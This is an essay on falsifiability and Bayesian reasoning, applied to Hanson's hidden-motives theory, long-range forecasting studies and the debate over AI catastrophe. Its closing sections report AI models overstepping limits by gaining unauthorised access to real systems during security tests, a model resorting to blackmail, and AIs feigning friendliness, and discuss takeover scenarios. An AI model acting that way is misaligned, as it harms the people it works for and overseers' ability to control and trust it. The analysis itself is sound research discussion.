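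A commenter on *Rationalists should beware rationalism* gave a similar example. Readers of the blog LessWrong had been discussing why people side with underdogs. One of them thought this seemed to contradict evolutionary theory, and said they had to explain the contradiction away or "abandon evolution". The commenter asked them to suppose that evolution gave a 99 per cent chance that people would dislike underdogs, and that creationism made it certain that people would like them. Discovering that people like underdogs would then divide the odds on evolution over creationism by 100. If the rest of biology had already put those odds at, say, 10<sup>20</sup> to 1, they would fall to 10<sup>18</sup> to 1, and nobody would notice the difference.

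The same failure would reduce a theory that started at even odds to odds of 1 to 100. Evolution would remain credible because so much other evidence supports it, and dividing a system into core and outlying claims doesn't supply that evidence. Homo hypocritus is much closer to the theory that started at even odds, so Hanson can't assume that it would remain credible too.

The underdog discussion also illustrates Riedel's worry. Readers produced five or six explanations, and the person who had raised the puzzle admitted that they all sounded good, which suggested that the standard for "sounds pretty good" was too low. Fitting a well-known fact gives an explanation only weak support when several rivals fit it too.

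Two other comments in that discussion support Hanson's side. According to one, being testable doesn't make a hypothesis more probable, so before anyone has done the test, a testable guess and an untestable one may be equally likely to be true. According to the other, we can test a claim through almost any link it has to other claims that eventually connect to things we see. Nobody can rerun the evolution of the brain, but psychologists can find out whether evading norms today takes more intelligence than obeying them. Hanson's maxim "Test Near, Apply Far" recommends something similar for subjects we can't test directly.

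### The dispute over *The Elephant in the Brain*

In their book, Simler and Hanson consider ten areas of life. For each, they describe the main purpose people usually give for what they do, list puzzles that this purpose explains badly, and propose another purpose. For example, people say medicine is for health, but Simler and Hanson argue that it is also a way to show we care about one another. That would explain why people buy so much treatment that does little for their health.

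Artir Kel reviewed the book on his blog, Nintil, in January 2018. He accepted most of the facts but thought that ignorance, bad incentives and inertia could explain them. Hanson replied that it is too easy to construct a separate explanation for each puzzle. If all we knew was that people are ignorant about medicine, we would expect them to buy too little of it as often as too much. Kel therefore needs an auxiliary assumption about which way people err, and another to explain why they err in the same way in so many times and places. Hanson says we have to multiply the priors of these assumptions together, so each one makes the whole explanation less probable.

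Suppose we are certain that people are ignorant about medicine. We give a probability of 0.5 to the assumption that they err towards buying too much, and 0.3 to the assumption that they do so nearly everywhere:

1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

If we give 0.3 to a hidden wish to show that we care, and 0.8 to the assumption that this wish raises spending nearly everywhere, we get

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

Hanson's explanation comes out as more probable. But the rule requires the probability of each assumption *given the ones before it*. Kel observes in *Ad hoc explanations*, his reply to Hanson, that people tend to recover naturally, so almost any herb or ritual will seem to work. If that is why people overrate medicine, they should overrate it nearly everywhere, because people recover naturally in every country. The 0.3 might then become 0.9, which would raise Kel's total to 0.45, above Hanson's.

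Kel also denied that his assumptions were ad hoc. He listed nine, including that people care about their health, that the body is very complex, and that people see patterns where there are none. He thought these were general truths that everyone already believed, whereas Hanson's theory was new and so deserved a much lower prior. The number of assumptions matters much less when all of them are nearly certain. Nine independent assumptions have a joint probability of about 0.76 if each has a probability of 0.97, but only about 0.39 if each has a probability of 0.9.

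Kel's argument relied most on the assumption that people overestimate medicine more than they underestimate it. He cited reviews which found that both doctors and patients tend to overestimate the benefits of treatment and underestimate its harms. Because the assumption already had independent support, it wasn't ad hoc in Gershman's sense. Kel traced the error to general biases, such as the illusion of control. Hanson objected that a bias which applies equally to everything can't explain why we overspend on medicine in particular, since "we can't over-consume everything". Kel answered that this was why he had described what is peculiar about medicine.

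Kel made the stronger case on this point, but some of his evidence is consistent with both views. He cited a 2017 study in which doctors estimated that about 20 per cent of care was unnecessary, and attributed it to fear of lawsuits and pressure from patients. The patients may have pressed for treatment because they overrated it, as Kel thinks, or because they wanted someone to show concern. Novelty also counts less heavily against Hanson than Kel suggests, because wanting to look caring is a familiar motive. The claim that people are strategically blind to this motive is less familiar, and Kel thought there was plenty of evidence for bias but little for strategic blindness.

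Hanson's best argument is that one idea explains puzzles in many areas. Suppose the general claim that people hide selfish motives from themselves has a probability of 0.3, and that if it is true, each of the book's ten explanations has a probability of 0.8. The probability that all ten are true is then 0.3 × 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.032. For ten unrelated explanations with a probability of 0.6 each, it is only 0.6<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.006. But if the unrelated explanations also had a probability of 0.8 each, it would be 0.107, so having a single idea is an advantage only if the separate explanations are individually doubtful.

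Hanson's theory needs auxiliary assumptions too. The writer Matthew Hutson, who reviewed the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, asked why Americans spend so much more on medicine than other people if medicine is about showing concern. Hanson answered that the book didn't claim to explain every variation, only that people under-acknowledge the motive. This applies the argument from core claims, and it is fair up to a point. Hutson replied that if most of the excess spending has some specifically American cause, showing concern can explain little of it. The book says that hidden motives are more than a minor correction to the usual story, so American spending is relevant to the core claim as evidence of how much the motive matters. Hanson also suggested that Americans spend heavily on medicine to support a national myth that they pioneered it, which is the kind of topic-specific assumption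 he had counted against Kel.

### The bets on health spending

Kel's theory implied that waste in medicine would shrink as knowledge improved, and that health spending would fall as a share of GDP in most developed countries. If people buy medicine to show concern, he argued, the waste should persist. He and Hanson proposed these bets:

| Proposed by | Stake | Terms | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kel | Kel wins $200 or loses about $400 | The evidence favours Kel's explanation of medicine over hidden motives, with the economist Bryan Caplan and the blogger RCAFDM as judges | After 5, 7 or 10 years |
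| Hanson | $10,000 at even odds | The share of GDP spent on medicine goes up in the highest-income quarter of nations | Ten years after January 2018 |
| Kel | $10,000 | No developed country spends more than 16.1 per cent of GDP on healthcare | 2058 |
| Kel | $10,000 | No country spends more than 21 per cent of GDP on healthcare | End of 2038 |

Neither Hanson nor Kel recorded an agreement to bet. Hanson thought it would be too hard to judge which explanation the evidence favoured. Kel refused Hanson's ten-year bet because he had never said that spending would fall so soon. He had offered the ten years for his own bet about the evidence, and complained that Hanson's quotation attached them to the claim about spending. Kel expected costs to keep rising for some time, since research can take decades to change medical practice. The limit of 16.1 per cent was a tenth below the American share at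 the time, about 17.9 per cent.

Hanson's bet would not have come due until January 2028. The OECD reports that average health spending in its member countries, which are mostly rich, rose from 8.8 per cent of GDP in 2019 to 9.2 per cent in 2022, after a higher peak during the pandemic. That tends to favour Hanson, though the OECD isn't the group he named, and he didn't say whether he meant the average share or the share in each country. The United States spent 17.6 per cent of GDP in 2023, which is below Kel's limit for 2038 but above his limit for 2058.

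Even a clear win for Hanson would be weak evidence about hidden motives. Kel also expected spending to rise over the ten years, so if we give a rise a probability of 0.95 on Hanson's theory and 0.9 on Kel's, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06. Ageing populations and expensive new treatments can push spending up whichever theory is right. Kel's bet for 2038 has a similar weakness, because he would win if the American share rose to 20 per cent, which would hardly show that waste was disappearing. Both men had replaced a question that mattered to their theories with one that was easier to judge but much less important.

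Researchers could build a better test from Kel's reply. He says that people understand surgery, dentistry and eye care better than most medicine, because these fields are closer to simple mechanics. If people overspend out of ignorance, they should waste less on a cataract operation than on treatments whose effects are hard to see. If they overspend to show concern, waste should depend more on whether friends and family will notice the treatment. Researchers would have to agree on a measure of waste before looking at the data, but they wouldn't have to wait until 2058.

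## Testing forecasts that reach decades ahead

Distant forecasts are often falsifiable but not testable in practice, because their outcomes won't be known for decades. If Hanson and Kel had agreed on their longest bet, they couldn't have settled it until 2058. A town deciding whether to build a sea wall wants to know how high the sea will be in 2080, but it has to decide long before anyone can take the measurement that tests the forecast.

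Many distant forecasts are also conditional. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied expert predictions since the 1980s. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, imagine two people in 1997 who are asked whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks its government has a 20 per cent chance of surviving, and a 90 per cent chance of getting the weapons if it does. The other reverses the two figures. Both arrive at the same forecast:

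0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The government survived and tested a weapon in 2006. The first forecaster was badly wrong about survival and the second about weapons, but someone who had recorded only the 18 per cent would score them equally. If the government had fallen in 1998, nobody could have tested either forecaster's prediction of what it would do if it survived.

Forecasts of events that can happen only once, or have never happened, are hard to test. We can check a weather forecaster's calibration over hundreds of days. But if someone gives a 30 per cent chance of a nuclear war this century, we will see only one outcome, and either outcome would be consistent with the forecast.

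### Twenty quiet years

Suppose one hypothesis puts the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, with each year independent of the others. Suppose also that twenty years pass without a catastrophe.

- If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, the probability of this is 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82.
- If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, it is 0.999<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.98.

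The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.82 ≈ 1.2 in favour of the lower risk. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now give the lower-risk one a probability of about 0.55. It would take about 254 years without a catastrophe to reach a likelihood ratio of 10. The disagreement still matters a great deal, because the higher-risk hypothesis implies a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century and the lower-risk one only 10 per cent.

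Quiet years are better evidence against very high estimates. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, twenty quiet years would have a probability of only 0.12, about an eighth of the probability under the lowest estimate. Similarly, if the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 per cent, 25 years without one had a probability of 0.28. Those years therefore favour a risk a billion times smaller by a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, although Tetlock and colleagues are right that we can never know which of the two was the true risk.

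Extinction is even harder to learn about, because nobody would be left to record it. The claim that humanity will survive until 2100 rules out extinction before then, but nobody could confirm afterwards that the claim was false. If anyone is alive to score the forecasts, a forecaster who gave extinction no chance will have a perfect score on that question.

It is also unclear how much we can infer from having survived so far, because philosophers disagree about which probability to use. One is the probability that humanity would last another twenty years, which is still 0.82 on one hypothesis and 0.98 on the other. Another is the probability that people who look back will find no extinction in their past. This is 1 on either hypothesis, so our survival would not favor either. The choice hardly matters for a risk this small, since even the first approach gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

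### Popper on predicting history

Popper thought that long-run history was unpredictable for a different reason. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks the belief, which he found in Marx among others, that history follows laws from which we can foretell its course. In the preface he gives roughly this argument:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We can't predict by scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.
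3. So we can't predict the future course of human history.

Popper supported the second step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could say in 1850 exactly what quantum theory would claim, and why, would already have had quantum theory. He also argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance.

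Popper limited his argument to developments that depend on new knowledge. He thought economists could still test a theory by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. He contrasted predicting that a typhoon is coming with predicting that a shelter will withstand one only if it is built in a certain way. An engineer can make the second, conditional kind of prediction without knowing anything about the future of science.

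Popper's argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts either. A chemist can't say what a future malaria vaccine will contain without inventing it, but she needs to know only how fast the field has been moving and what obstacles remain to give a 40 per cent chance that somebody will have found a much better vaccine by 2050. She may be badly wrong, but Popper's argument doesn't show that her estimate is worthless. The argument does give her a reason to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1 when the outcome depends on discoveries.

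The forecasts that Popper's argument does not apply to are also the hardest to check, so people who rely on them need an indirect test.

### Testing near and applying far

Companies often asked Robin Hanson whether prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events, can forecast the distant future. In his December 2008 post "Test Near, Apply Far", he says he tells them yes. He would test any doubts about the markets on questions that resolve quickly, rather than on distant topics, because we can then compare many of the markets' forecasts with forecasts made in other ways. If the markets do well on those questions, we can use them on questions whose results we can't check in time.

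Hanson thought the same about theories and concepts. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, summarizes his view as saying that we should avoid inventing abstractions that deal only with distant things, and make sure that the ones we use are already useful for nearby things. New ideas are easy to produce, so an idea that nobody can check has many equally plausible competitors.

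The advice assumes that a method which beats its rivals over six months will also beat them over thirty years. Readers of the post gave several reasons to doubt this. One pointed out that weather changes daily while gravity stays the same, and that a short test may only show that a method fits a passing fad. Another mentioned the investor Warren Buffett, whose methods aren't meant to beat the market in the short term, so a quick test could have rejected them. Testers also have to guard against experts who know how to game a test, like Olszewski and Sandroni's ignorant expert.

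Markets also have practical problems. A reader who ran one had never gone further than 24 months ahead, because it was hard to decide in advance how to judge a distant question and hard to keep traders interested. Traders in some commodity markets do price further ahead. Another reader reported that oil for December 2017 was then priced at $85 a barrel. When the month came, American crude sold for about $58. One bad miss is weak evidence about a method, but each such result takes nine years to collect.

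Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection. He asked Hanson how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson answered that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and that it might not have been enough to do a decent job. Two days later, in a comment on Hanson's *Friendly Projects vs. Products* (2008), Yudkowsky said that testing an AI wasn't a solution to the problem of making it safe because the context is "not i.i.d.", or not independent and identically distributed. He meant that the cases people test aren't drawn from the same population as the cases that matter. Hanson asked why people would learn *nothing* useful about later AI systems from testing ones near the human level.

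Hanson's question applies to any distant forecast. The cases we can test a method on are never exactly the ones we care about, so it matters how different they are. Hanson could also argue that an untested method is no better placed to deal with novelty than one that has worked on similar cases. That is a good reason to prefer the tested method, but not to trust it very much. To find out how much trust it deserves, someone has to check distant forecasts whose dates have already passed.

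### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reports that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of anecdotes. Believers list old predictions that came true, and sceptics list ones that failed. He looked for systematic studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one that aimed to evaluate at least 400 of them, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of this work.

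Many forecasts were too vague to judge. A group predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A forecast from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, and the researchers had to estimate the true number because their sources gave figures for other years.

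Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 per cent chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90 per cent. Muehlhauser adds that most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies went back to see how the forecasts had turned out.

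Even a precise forecast that comes close is hard to judge without a simple method to compare it with. A forecaster predicted in 1972 that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The real figure was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3 per cent too high. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecaster overestimated the *rise* by about a quarter. Extending the recent trend might have given a better or worse result, and most of the old studies don't include such a comparison.

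Muehlhauser thought that Tetlock's work avoided most of these faults, though little of it involved long-range forecasts. Most forecasts in Tetlock's best-known tournament covered one to six months. An older project had included a few questions about the next 25 years. Muehlhauser noted that most of these would have answers by 2022, and Tetlock and his colleagues thank him for prompting them to check.

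### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In 1988, 13 people estimated the chances that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same questions about a slightly different list and also considered 40 possible changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if the topic was a serious part of their professional work, which gave them 4 nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

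The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores (0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
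| Changes over 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Experts' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts did clearly better than the others, and their warnings were more reliable. When they gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of acquiring the weapons, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the non-experts. The experts' average score worsened from about 0.02 at 5 years to 0.05 at 25 years, but always predicting no change would have scored 0.12 at 25 years. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and everyone's accuracy fell more than twice as fast as it did on nuclear weapons as the forecasts reached further ahead.

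This is the best evidence so far that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it is thin. The five nuclear changes involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea count once for each year in which people made forecasts. Two of the three, India and Pakistan, tested their weapons within weeks of each other. The statistical tests treat every country at every time horizon as a separate case, which makes the result look firmer than it is. The researchers also admit they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a fighting chance".

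The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the nuclear experts gave 11 per cent and the others gave 18. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better because their estimate was lower. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, that lower estimate would have given them the worse score. For the next hundred years, the experts and the others gave almost the same estimates, 40 and 42 per cent, so the experts' better score doesn't help us decide whom to believe about the period to 2097.

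The Brier score is also a poor test of small probabilities. Suppose one person gives a disaster a chance of 1 in 20 and another gives it 1 in 1,000. If the disaster happens, they score 0.90 and 0.998, which hardly differ. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such cases, which would give about 3.0 and 6.9, penalising the second person much more heavily. No scoring rule helps if nobody survives the disaster.

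Forecasts for different periods can be checked against each other without waiting for the outcome. If the risk stays constant, a forecaster who sees a 20 per cent chance of something in 5 years should give 36 per cent for 10 years and 67 per cent for 25, because 1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 0.36 and 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67. People in the study came fairly close to this rule, but those whose 5-year estimate was 10 per cent or more mostly raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest. A forecaster may have a good reason to break the rule, such as expecting the risk to fall, and may also follow it perfectly from a bad starting figure.

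Tetlock and colleagues describe the dispute over long-range forecasting in Lakatos's terms. The sceptics' core belief is that small accidents send history off course, and they can dismiss any successful forecast as luck or the result of an easy question. Their opponents can blame any failure on rushed forecasters or an immature science. The researchers call both research programmes "non-falsifiable", meaning that neither side has said what results would change its mind. They suggest that each side commit to numerical predictions. Sceptics might expect experts to have no advantage beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while their opponents might expect an advantage of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

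Suppose both sides had made those commitments before the study. The nuclear experts had an advantage of 0.4 on this scale. If we assume normal distributions, that result would have been about 800 times as probable on the optimists' view as on the sceptics'. The border experts did slightly worse than the others, which would have been about six times as probable on the sceptics' view as on the optimists'. The figure of 800 depends on how unlikely the sceptics thought an extreme result was, and they would probably have allowed for more surprises if they had chosen the numbers themselves. But nobody made these commitments, and sceptics can still say that the researchers picked the questions.

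### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 169 people, some of them experts on such threats and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. From June to October they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the organisers give the median forecasts for 2100:

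| | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence as Bayesians should. They suggest that participants looked for support for what they already believed, especially when no result was likely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those people sincerely expected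 the danger to arrive late.

The estimates themselves may be unreliable. A commenter on the announcement cited a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but that it probably mattered less for participants who had already thought about the subject. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. According to another commenter, 51 per cent of the experts and 19 per cent of the superforecasters dropped out.

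Nobody could wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, so the organisers tried an indirect test that Hanson hadn't proposed. They asked participants to predict what other participants would predict. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This skill may be a sign of good judgement, and anyone can measure it within weeks. But it tests knowledge of the future only if the other participants are right, and someone who sees a danger that most have missed could easily fail.

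### Early accuracy and views on extinction

The tournament also allowed a direct trial of "Test Near, Apply Far". *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by the middle of 2025. If the people who did best on these questions had also given unusually high or low estimates of extinction risk, that would have been some reason to move towards their view.

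The correlations between forecasters' early accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule about trends.

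Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology and too cautious about AI. They had estimated how likely AI systems were to reach the levels that they in fact reached on four tests:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
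| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Popper might have expected the forecasters to do badly, because these questions were about the growth of knowledge. The results favour the experts, who were also more worried about AI. The four tests aren't independent, since fast progress in language models raised all the scores together. We therefore can't multiply the likelihood ratios, which would give about 65, and the combined ratio may not be much higher than the ratio for a single test. The results also support the experts only on how fast AI would improve. None of the 38 answers bears directly on whether better AI leads to extinction.

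The lack of a correlation is weak evidence against Hanson's method. Most of the participants were good forecasters, so differences in skill were small and luck could easily hide them. There were also only 38 questions, several of which rose or fell together. A stronger reason to expect little from the comparison is that the people most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed on 45 short-run indicators. When two views predict the same thing for the next few years, we can't learn which is right by watching those years.

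The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to look for questions on which the two sides of the debate about AI risk disagreed. One group gave AI a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other gave it 0.12 per cent. The participants searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds the most. To move a sceptic from 0.12 to 20 per cent, an event would have to be about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Few events by 2030 would be that informative, though several weaker signs could add up to as much if they were independent.

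The tournament's next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and experts gave it 9 per cent. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does, but only 0.99/0.91 ≈ 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't.

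## The charge that arguments for AI catastrophe cannot be refuted

Critics often tell people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe that nothing could prove them wrong. The complaint is usually about Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI far more capable than people, the AI will kill everyone on Earth.

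### The core of the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares don't label their claims as central or outlying, but their conclusion depends on four of them:

1. Developers can't choose what an AI ends up wanting. Its preferences will be almost impossible to predict and almost certainly different from ours.
2. A far more capable AI will kill us as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.
3. People won't be able to stop it.
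4. Developers get only one try. They can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on one that isn't.

To be 95 per cent sure of all four, someone needs to give each one a probability of nearly 99 per cent, given the ones before it. If each one gets 90 per cent, the conclusion gets only 66 per cent.

Most of the rest of the book is not central to its argument. One of its three parts is a story about an imaginary AI called Sable, and readers can reject every detail of it without giving up any of the four claims. A comparison with evolution matters more, because it is the main support for the first claim. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but nobody could have predicted from this that people would enjoy ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be just as hard to use the way developers trained an AI to predict what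 it will want.

A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat us, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The first two are central to the book's thesis, which is about what follows if someone builds such an AI. The third matters for predicting what will happen, but it hardly affects the thesis. Governments might ban superhuman AI, for example, and the thesis could still be true.

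By Popper's criterion the thesis is falsifiable, since it rules out a world in which people live for decades alongside a superhuman AI built with current methods. But nobody can make that observation without taking the risk, and if the thesis is true, nobody will be left to report the result. Supporters could also say that any AI that leaves us alive isn't capable enough yet. To rule out that reply, they would have to say beforehand what a sufficiently capable AI could do. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes losing control as the "default outcome", which is more cautious but harder to refute, because one case of survival might be an exception.

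### The charge from Mechanize

The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, made the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they think a theory about how training shapes an AI should also predict something about existing AIs. If a theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

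Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about AI long before language models appeared. Barnett and colleagues also complain that the two didn't expect AIs with today's abilities to be easy to make friendly, and that when this happened, they said their theory had always allowed for it. If that is accurate, it resembles what Popper criticised in Marx's followers, and Lakatos would call the programme degenerating.

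Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence of what it wants, because developers trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

The comparison is a little unfair, because we know a great deal about why people bake for their coworkers. If training would make an AI act friendly whatever it wanted, then its friendliness is nearly as probable on one view as on the other. Suppose a safe AI behaves well in 99.9 per cent of tests and a dangerous one in 98 per cent:

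- One good result favours safety by a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.98 ≈ 1.02.
- One bad result favours danger by 0.02/0.001 = 20.
- A hundred good results in a row favour safety by about 7, if the tests are independent.

Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. But the weak evidence accumulates as good behaviour continues, unless one cause, such as having learned to play a friendly role, explains all of it. Gershman's conspiracy theorist relied on the same kind of assumption. The assumption is more reasonable for AIs, since developers do train them to act friendly, but the better an AI plays the role, the harder it is to explain why it sometimes fails.

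In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list some of those failures, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say their theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are human failings. Neither side seems to have said in advance which kinds of misbehaviour would count as alien, so the list is weak evidence for either view. Barnett and colleagues admit that AIs do act in alien ways when people feed them inputs designed to break their safeguards, but set these cases aside because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such inputs. They may be right, but this excludes the evidence that best fits Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. An AI also wouldn't have to be alien to be dangerous, since one with ordinary human ambitions and enough power could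 do terrible harm.

The critics' best argument compares evolution with gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it. Evolution could change only our genes, which contain nothing that we learn during our lives, whereas gradient descent adjusts everything that determines how an AI behaves. The critics therefore expect training to control an AI's behaviour much more closely than evolution controlled ours. Researchers can test this by checking whether existing models still behave as they were trained to in unfamiliar situations.

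### Replies to the charge

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues criticized them for insisting on one kind of evidence. The commenter has a point, because theoretical arguments can be very good. Halley used one to predict a comet's return, but he relied on a theory that had already passed many tests, and no theory of what AIs want has a comparable record.

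A better reply is that a prediction can only help decide between people who disagree about it. Those who warned about AI expected general, capable systems within a few decades, when many others thought this was impossible or centuries away. They deserve some credit for that, but it doesn't support their view over that of Barnett and colleagues, who also expect very capable AI and disagree about what happens next. This still doesn't excuse a side that refuses to make predictions.

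In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid using physics. AI forecasters have neither a record of similar cases nor an accepted theory, so they have to rely on judgement, and nobody can measure how good their judgement is on events this rare. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly contrasts these estimates with the work of John Graunt, who used London's parish records in 1662 to work out that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six, a figure anyone could check by redoing the sums.

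This is a good reason not to take a figure such as 20 per cent literally. It applies to 0.1 per cent as well, though, so it doesn't show that the risk is low.

### What would count against "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. Their core claims seem to be that AI changes the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which takes decades, and that people can keep control of it by ordinary means such as audits, regulation and good security. The question of how soon an AI will pass some difficult test is peripheral to their view, because they distinguish what AI can do from how widely people use it.

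Fast adoption would count against the first half. If AI took over most office work within five years of being able to do it, the comparison with electricity would look weak. But "normal" is broad enough to fit a lot of evidence that might otherwise count against the view, since electricity eventually changed almost everything too. The view would be easier to test if Narayanan and Kapoor named a speed of adoption they would consider abnormal.

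The second half would be hard to defend if AIs repeatedly escaped control outside the laboratory and the ordinary remedies didn't work. It has one advantage over the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares, which is that a disaster that killed a million people could refute it and most people would survive to learn that it was wrong. But a few years without a disaster are weak evidence for it, as the calculation about quiet years showed.

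Barnett and colleagues expect AI to change the world much more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they also think people can make it safe by trial and error. They deny that there will be a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist us and AIs strong enough to kill us all. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time in that middle range too, when developers should see problems and fix them. A disastrous failure with no precedent in weaker systems would be evidence against their view, and so would fixes that stopped working as AIs became more capable.

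Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute reported. Anthropic had turned off some safeguards for the tests. It blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both sides can say they expected such incidents, but they disagree about whether the fixes will hold.

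### Looking for events that would change minds

After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024.

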